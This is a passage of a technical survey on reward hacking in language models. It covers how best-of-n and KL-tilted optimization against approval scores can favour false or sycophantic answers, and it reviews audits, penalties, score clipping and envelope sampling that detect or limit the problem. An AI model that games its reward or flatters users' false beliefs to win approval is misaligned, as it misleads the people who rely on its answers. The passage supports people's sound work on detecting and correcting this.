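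That result supports the view that people respond to the quantity of information. It does not establish whether true positions benefit more than false ones, which depends on how much persuasive material a model can produce for each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. These experiments do not establish that persuasion favors truth either, because a relevant fact can support a misleading conclusion.

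These studies mostly measured changes in what people believed, while an approval score measures how people judge an answer. The studies also reported averages and rates, such as the share of wrong answers that people accepted or the share of claims that were accurate. These cannot determine L(β) for human approval, because L(β) also depends on how widely approval varies among true answers and among false answers to the same prompt.

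The upper tail is especially hard to measure with few raters. If 60% of people would approve of an answer, five randomly chosen raters will all approve of it about 8% of the time. So in a large set of answers with five ratings each, many of the perfect scores could belong to ordinary answers that happened to draw favorable raters.

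## Testing an approval score and choosing a budget or a correction

A developer who has a base policy, an approval score and a way to label answers can estimate L(β) before optimizing anything. The estimate is reliable only for weak and moderate tilts, so it is most useful for finding a safe budget or rejecting a bad score early.

### Estimating the log-odds shift

The steps, in order, are:

1. Collect prompts like those the model will face, and divide them at random into a selection half and a held-out half.
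2. Draw many answers to each prompt from the base policy, using the same system prompt and temperature that the optimization will use.
3. Label each answer true or false without looking at its score.
4. Score the answers. For each prompt and a range of β, average exp(βr) over the true answers to get M_T and over the false ones to get M_F.
5. Plot L(β) = log M_T − log M_F, and mark its peak and the point where it returns to zero.
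6. Convert those values of β to nats, using β times the tilted mean score minus log Z.
7. Choose a budget on the selection half, then measure its effect on the held-out half.

Each prompt has its own curve. To choose one β for all of them, the developer calculates the true share p·M_T/Z on each prompt and averages the shares. The held-out half matters because the highest point on a noisy curve tends to overestimate the true value there, another case of the winner's curse.

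For best-of-n, the same labeled answers give the true share at every n up to the size of the pool. If c_j is 1 when the answer ranked j-th from the bottom is true and 0 otherwise, and the pool has K answers, Gui and colleagues use the estimate

true share at n = Σ_j [C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n)] · c_j,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight on c_j is the probability that the answer at rank j is the best of n answers drawn without replacement. The estimate has no bias for n up to K, provided tied answers share their average label.

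A labeler who finds the same answers persuasive as the raters did can hide the failure the test is meant to detect. In the two-point example, L is zero at β = 5. If the labeler marks half of the false answers scoring 0.95 as true, only one label in 40 is wrong, but the estimate of L(5) rises to 0.49. The developer would then expect a true share of 64% when the actual share is 50%. A language model trained on similar preference data is therefore a risky labeler. Reference answers, executable tests and experts with time to check sources are safer.

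### Why the estimate fails at large β

As β grows, a few high-scoring answers supply most of the average of exp(βr). The relative variance of that average over m answers is (M(2β)/M(β)² − 1)/m, so when β is large, the m answers are about as informative as a much smaller number of equally weighted ones. The *effective sample fraction* is

M(β)²/M(2β),

which equals exp(−β²σ²) for Gaussian scores. At βσ = 2, it is 1.8%, so 10,000 answers act like about 180.

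In the main Gaussian example, suppose a developer labels 5,000 true and 5,000 false answers to the prompt. At β = 1, where L peaks at 0.25, the estimate of L has a standard error of about 0.03. At β = 2, where L returns to zero, the standard error is about 0.30, so the reversal point is uncertain by about ±0.6. By β = 3, the formula gives an effective sample size of less than one for the false answers.

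At large β, the error usually makes the estimated L too high, so truth looks safer than it is. Half of M_F at β = 3 comes from false answers scoring above 4.5, and more often than not, a sample of 5,000 false answers includes none of these. The estimate of M_F is then too low. The estimate of M_T is less affected because true answers' scores vary less. Calculating the effective fraction from the same pool does not reliably reveal the problem, because the pool is missing the answers that would lower that fraction.

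An effective sample size of at least 100 from m answers in a Gaussian class requires β²σ² to be at most log(m/100). The KL divergence of the tilted class from the original class is half of β²σ², so 10,000 answers are enough for estimates up to 2.3 nats, and a million are enough up to 4.6 nats. Enlarging the pool is therefore an inefficient way to study strong optimization, since doubling the divergence here takes 100 times as many answers.

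With a pool of m answers, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/m of the base policy's answers score above the highest one in the pool, but we learn nothing else about those higher scores. For 10,000 answers, up to about three in 10,000 could score higher. Best-of-n with a moderate n would still rarely return such an answer, but a strong tilt could return one almost every time.

### What mean margins and pairwise accuracy miss

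Developers commonly check a reward model by its mean margin, which is δ when true answers are compared with false ones, or by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Rare answers barely affect either measure. If one false answer in 1,000 moves from an ordinary score to 4 points above the best true answer, pairwise accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. If that move is a 6-point increase, the mean margin falls by 0.006. But once β reaches log(1,000)/4, or about 1.7, false answers must have a larger share than they had at β = 0.

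In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, the worst answers had the noisiest scores. One version of the score ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but average quality under best-of-n peaked at n = 32 and had fallen 0.60 by n = 512, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73.

Pairwise accuracy worked better with real reward models than these examples suggest. The six reward models that failed on the programming benchmark MBPP+ ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so checking pairwise accuracy would have raised doubts about all six. Gui and colleagues compared how well different statistics predicted where a lower n would help on held-out prompts. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers ranked a case that needed a lower n above one that did not 98.3% of the time, and pairwise accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spread of the upper tail of scores, which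 requires no labels, did so 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A score can have good pairwise accuracy but very poor accuracy among its top-scoring answers, though in these data that happened only in simulation.

### Capping n with a labeled audit

Gui and colleagues choose n by checking whether the highest-scoring answers are more accurate than average. For each prompt with 32 answers, they subtract the accuracy of all 32 from the accuracy of the four with the highest scores, then average these differences over prompts to get the *tail excess*. If it is negative on one half of the prompts, they choose the n from 1 to 32 with the highest accuracy on that half and test it on the other half. If it is positive, they keep n = 32. They then swap the halves and repeat, a procedure called cross-fitting.

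Across 65 combinations of reward model and task, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of the gain came from the six failing combinations, where it averaged 9.2 points. For the three reward models with the largest losses, the best cap was n = 1, which ignores the score and returns a random answer. In those cases, the audit was useful mainly for showing that the reward model was lowering accuracy.

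Gui and colleagues also tested a softer method than limiting n. They kept all 32 answers and chose among them with probabilities that rose exponentially with rank, setting the strength of this weighting on the selection half. Accuracy on the six failing combinations rose by 9.2 points, as it had when they limited n. This suggests that detecting the failure matters more than how the developer then reduces the optimization pressure.

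The audit requires labels for every answer, about 16,000 per task in this study, but the labels do not depend on the reward model, so the developer can use one labeled pool to test any number of scores. The developer has to decide how much of the ranking counts as the top. The top four of 32 matter most for n near 8. When Gui and colleagues used the top eight, Eurus narrowly passed, and when they used the top two, another reward model failed on science questions. The developer cannot derive a safe β from a cap on n, because the audit uses only ranks.

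### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. HedgeTune searches for this threshold using answers that have both proxy and true rewards, so it too needs labels.

Gui and colleagues describe HedgeTune as converting scores to ranks and then finding a root. For best-of-n, the derivative of the true share is zero when truth and log U are uncorrelated among the answers that best-of-n returns. Increasing n raises the true share if they are positively correlated and lowers it if they are negatively correlated.

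In the paper's demonstration, HedgeTune recovered the threshold for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. When n was too small for soft best-of-n to reach the threshold at any strength λ, HedgeTune returned the best available setting.

The average true reward under methods such as best-of-n can change direction more than once, contrary to the theory behind the search. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. But suppose that, ranked by score, 30% of the bottom half of base answers are true, along with 70% of those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, 30% of those between the 95th and 99.9th, and all of the top 0.1%. The share of true answers under best-of-n then rises from 48% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 4, falls to 36% near n = 75 and climbs to 91% by n = 2,000. A root-finder could settle on n = 75, the worst choice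 in that range. The theorem by Gui and colleagues allows such repeated turns. A developer can avoid the problem by plotting the whole curve before accepting a root.

### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for best-of-n that needs no labels. As the model produces answers to a query, the rule fits two bell curves to their scores, treating the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the lower curve has the larger standard deviation, the rule calculates the crossover n* from the fitted means and standard deviations. Sampling stops when the number of answers reaches 32 or n*, whichever is larger, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

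In the main Gaussian example, n* is about 12, so with a perfect fit the rule would stop at its minimum of 32 samples, where the true share is past its peak but still above its base value. A perfect fit is unlikely there, though, because the two curves overlap so heavily that their sum has a single peak. The fitting procedure also doesn't ensure that the two curves correspond to true and false answers rather than, say, long and short ones.

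The table gives accuracy with a planned budget of 8,192 samples, on the mathematics and programming problems described in the previous section:

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Hacking subset, no stopping | Hacking subset, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
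| Skywork Qwen 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen AI RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule used a fifth to a third fewer samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it was weak protection against reward hacking. With Skywork Qwen 1.7B, fixing n at 32 gave 15.8% on the hacking subset, twice what early stopping achieved, although it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by nearly 5 points.

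The rule's main risk is swapping the classes, which happens when incorrect answers have the higher mean score. Using labeled answers, Yano and colleagues estimate that incorrect answers had the higher mean and correct ones had the larger spread on 1.4% of problems, so the rule could stop before accuracy recovered. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduces this to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of problems where stopping could help from 70.8% to 57.2%. These figures assume that the fit separates correct from incorrect answers, so they exclude cases where it fails to do so.

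A swap more often leaves the developer unprotected. On the 9.7% of problems where incorrect answers had both the higher mean and at least as large a spread, the rule never stops, because it treats the wider curve as the correct one. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often had the higher mean score when users pushed for a false belief, so swaps may be much more common in those cases. This makes the label-free rule a poor choice for sycophancy.

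### The smallest penalty that restores the base share

A developer who wants to keep a strong tilt can change the score instead. Subtracting c from every false answer's score divides M_F(β) by exp(βc). If L(β) is negative, the subtraction that makes M_F equal to M_T is

c = (1/β) log(M_F(β)/M_T(β)) = −L(β)/β,

and it returns the true share exactly to its base value. Shapira and colleagues derive this correction for agreement with a user's false belief, in their Theorem 6, as the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing.

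They also show that, among all policies that meet the constraint, the resulting policy is the closest to the uncorrected optimum in KL divergence. This divergence splits into two parts, one for the shares of the two classes and one for the relative probabilities within each class. The penalty makes the second part zero because it is the same for all false answers, and it changes the shares only as much as the constraint requires.

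In the main Gaussian example at β = 3, L is −0.75, so c is 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from the score of every false answer raises the share of true answers from 32% to 50%. The corrected policy is only 0.07 nats from the uncorrected one, and the mean approval score, measured without the penalty, falls from 4.18 to 4.00.

The right penalty depends on β. In this example it is 0.25β − 0.5, which is zero at β = 2 and 0.5 at β = 4. A developer who sets the penalty at 0.25 and then trains at β = 4 gets a true share of 27%. The right penalty also differs between prompts, so a single value will be too small for some and larger than necessary for others.

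Applying the penalty during training requires a detector that identifies false answers. If the detector misses a random 10% of them, the true share at β = 3 is 47%, close to the target. But if it misses only those that score above 4.5, about one in 8,000 false answers, the true share is 39%, because these answers supply half of M_F. Overall accuracy is therefore as poor a guide for a detector as it is for a reward model, since the highest-scoring false answers have the most effect. The original proposal requires detecting agreement, which is often easier because it only involves comparing the answer with the user's stated view.

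A developer who has already trained a model can avoid the effective sample problem that arises when calculating c from base-policy samples. If training reached the tilted policy, L(β) for a prompt is the log-odds of a true answer from the trained model minus the log-odds from the base model. With 1,000 labeled answers from each model, the standard error of c in this example would be about 0.03. The developer can then retrain with the penalty and measure again.

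Shapira and colleagues present the penalty as a theoretical result. With a reliable detector, a developer could also apply more than the minimum penalty. Subtracting a full point from false answers at β = 3 would raise the true share to 90%.

### Bounding and reshaping scores

Putting a ceiling on the scores does not require a detector. In the main example, clipping every score at 2 raises the true share at β = 3 from 32% to 58%, above the 56% that the original scores reach at their best β. The ceiling removes the range where false answers are much more common than true ones and keeps the middle range, where true answers have the advantage.

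Clipping lowers the share of true answers when they have the longer upper tail. If we swap the labels so that true answers have the lower mean but the larger variance, the same ceiling reduces the true share at β = 3 from 68% to 42%. A developer therefore needs labels to choose the ceiling, even though training doesn't require a detector.

Smooth transformations work similarly. Replacing r with the predicted probability that a rater prefers the answer to a fixed reference answer compresses high scores into a narrow range below 1. This affects the tilt but not best-of-n. A ceiling does affect best-of-n, because the answers that reach it become tied and best-of-n then chooses among them at random.

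Bounded scores also make the test more reliable. If all scores lie within a range of width w, the effective sample fraction is at least 1/cosh²(βw/2), whatever their distribution. For scores between 0 and 1 at β = 3, this is 18%, so 10,000 answers give an effective sample size of at least 1,800. A known maximum score also limits the weight of unseen answers that score higher than any in the pool.

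### Pessimistic selection

Other methods lower the scores of answers that the reward model may be overrating. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when it is heavier. It needs no truth labels, but Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if it belongs to correct answers, and that the combined distribution of scores does not show whether it does. Gui and colleagues could not compare their audit with Best-of-Tails because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires.

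Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize each answer according to how unusual it is. They train a small network on the base policy's answers to training problems to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network's predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those it was trained on. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires no truth labels, but choosing the multiple does.

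They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B and a reward model called OASST, training the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

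The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. But the method in the last column, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical-looking answer, did better than the combination on two of the three. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from relying less on a poor score. The decline on GSM8K was far larger than any that Gui and colleagues found on that benchmark with other reward models and a different base policy.

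The information in the reward model's representation mattered. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own version at the best penalty strength.

The larger concern for truth is that unusual answers are sometimes correct. When the base policy usually repeats a misconception on a prompt, the correct answer is unusual, so this penalty would favor the misconception. A developer can still run the adjusted score through the same test on the same labeled answers.

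### Labeling the answers that optimization will reach

Base-policy samples rarely include the answers that a strong tilt favors, so labeling more of these samples is inefficient. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which chooses different answers to label. The developer uses the labels to correct the score, for example by rewriting the instructions of a language-model judge, and then optimizes against the corrected score.

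Their starting point is a bound on the cost of optimizing a corrected score r when the true objective is h:

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

Here J is the true objective minus the KL penalty, π_h and π_r are the policies optimized for h and r, and ρ is the distribution that supplies the answers for labeling. The variance is the error that remains after correction, measured on ρ. The factor C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under any policy that optimization might produce to its probability under ρ. If ρ almost never produces an answer that the optimized policy often gives, C is very large and a small measured error provides no useful guarantee.

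To minimize C, envelope sampling gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability it would have under any plausible corrected score. In practice, the developer first optimizes a model for the current, flawed score and samples answers from it, then keeps each answer with a probability that is higher for answers the optimized model is less likely to produce. The kept answers include those that the flawed score overrates and some that a corrected score might promote.

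Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many fewer labels are needed with envelope samples than with base-policy samples, for a model with one good answer and K equally rare bad answers that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad answers with a combined base probability of 1%, the judge scores each one point above the good answer, and β is 10. In the theorem's worst case, correction applies only to the exact answers that were labeled. With 7,000 labels on base-policy samples, the optimized model still gives a bad answer at least 96% of the time, with 95% confidence. With about 1,540 labels on envelope samples, all the bad answers are labeled, with the same confidence, and the model then almost never gives one. A real judge generalizes from its labels to similar answers, so it would need fewer labels with either kind of sample.

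They report that in experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with base-policy samples did not. The method's true objective can be any expert judgment, so the method protects truth only if the experts assess truth. The guarantee also assumes that the true objective and the corrected score both stay within a set distance of the current score. They acknowledge that a developer typically cannot verify this assumption.
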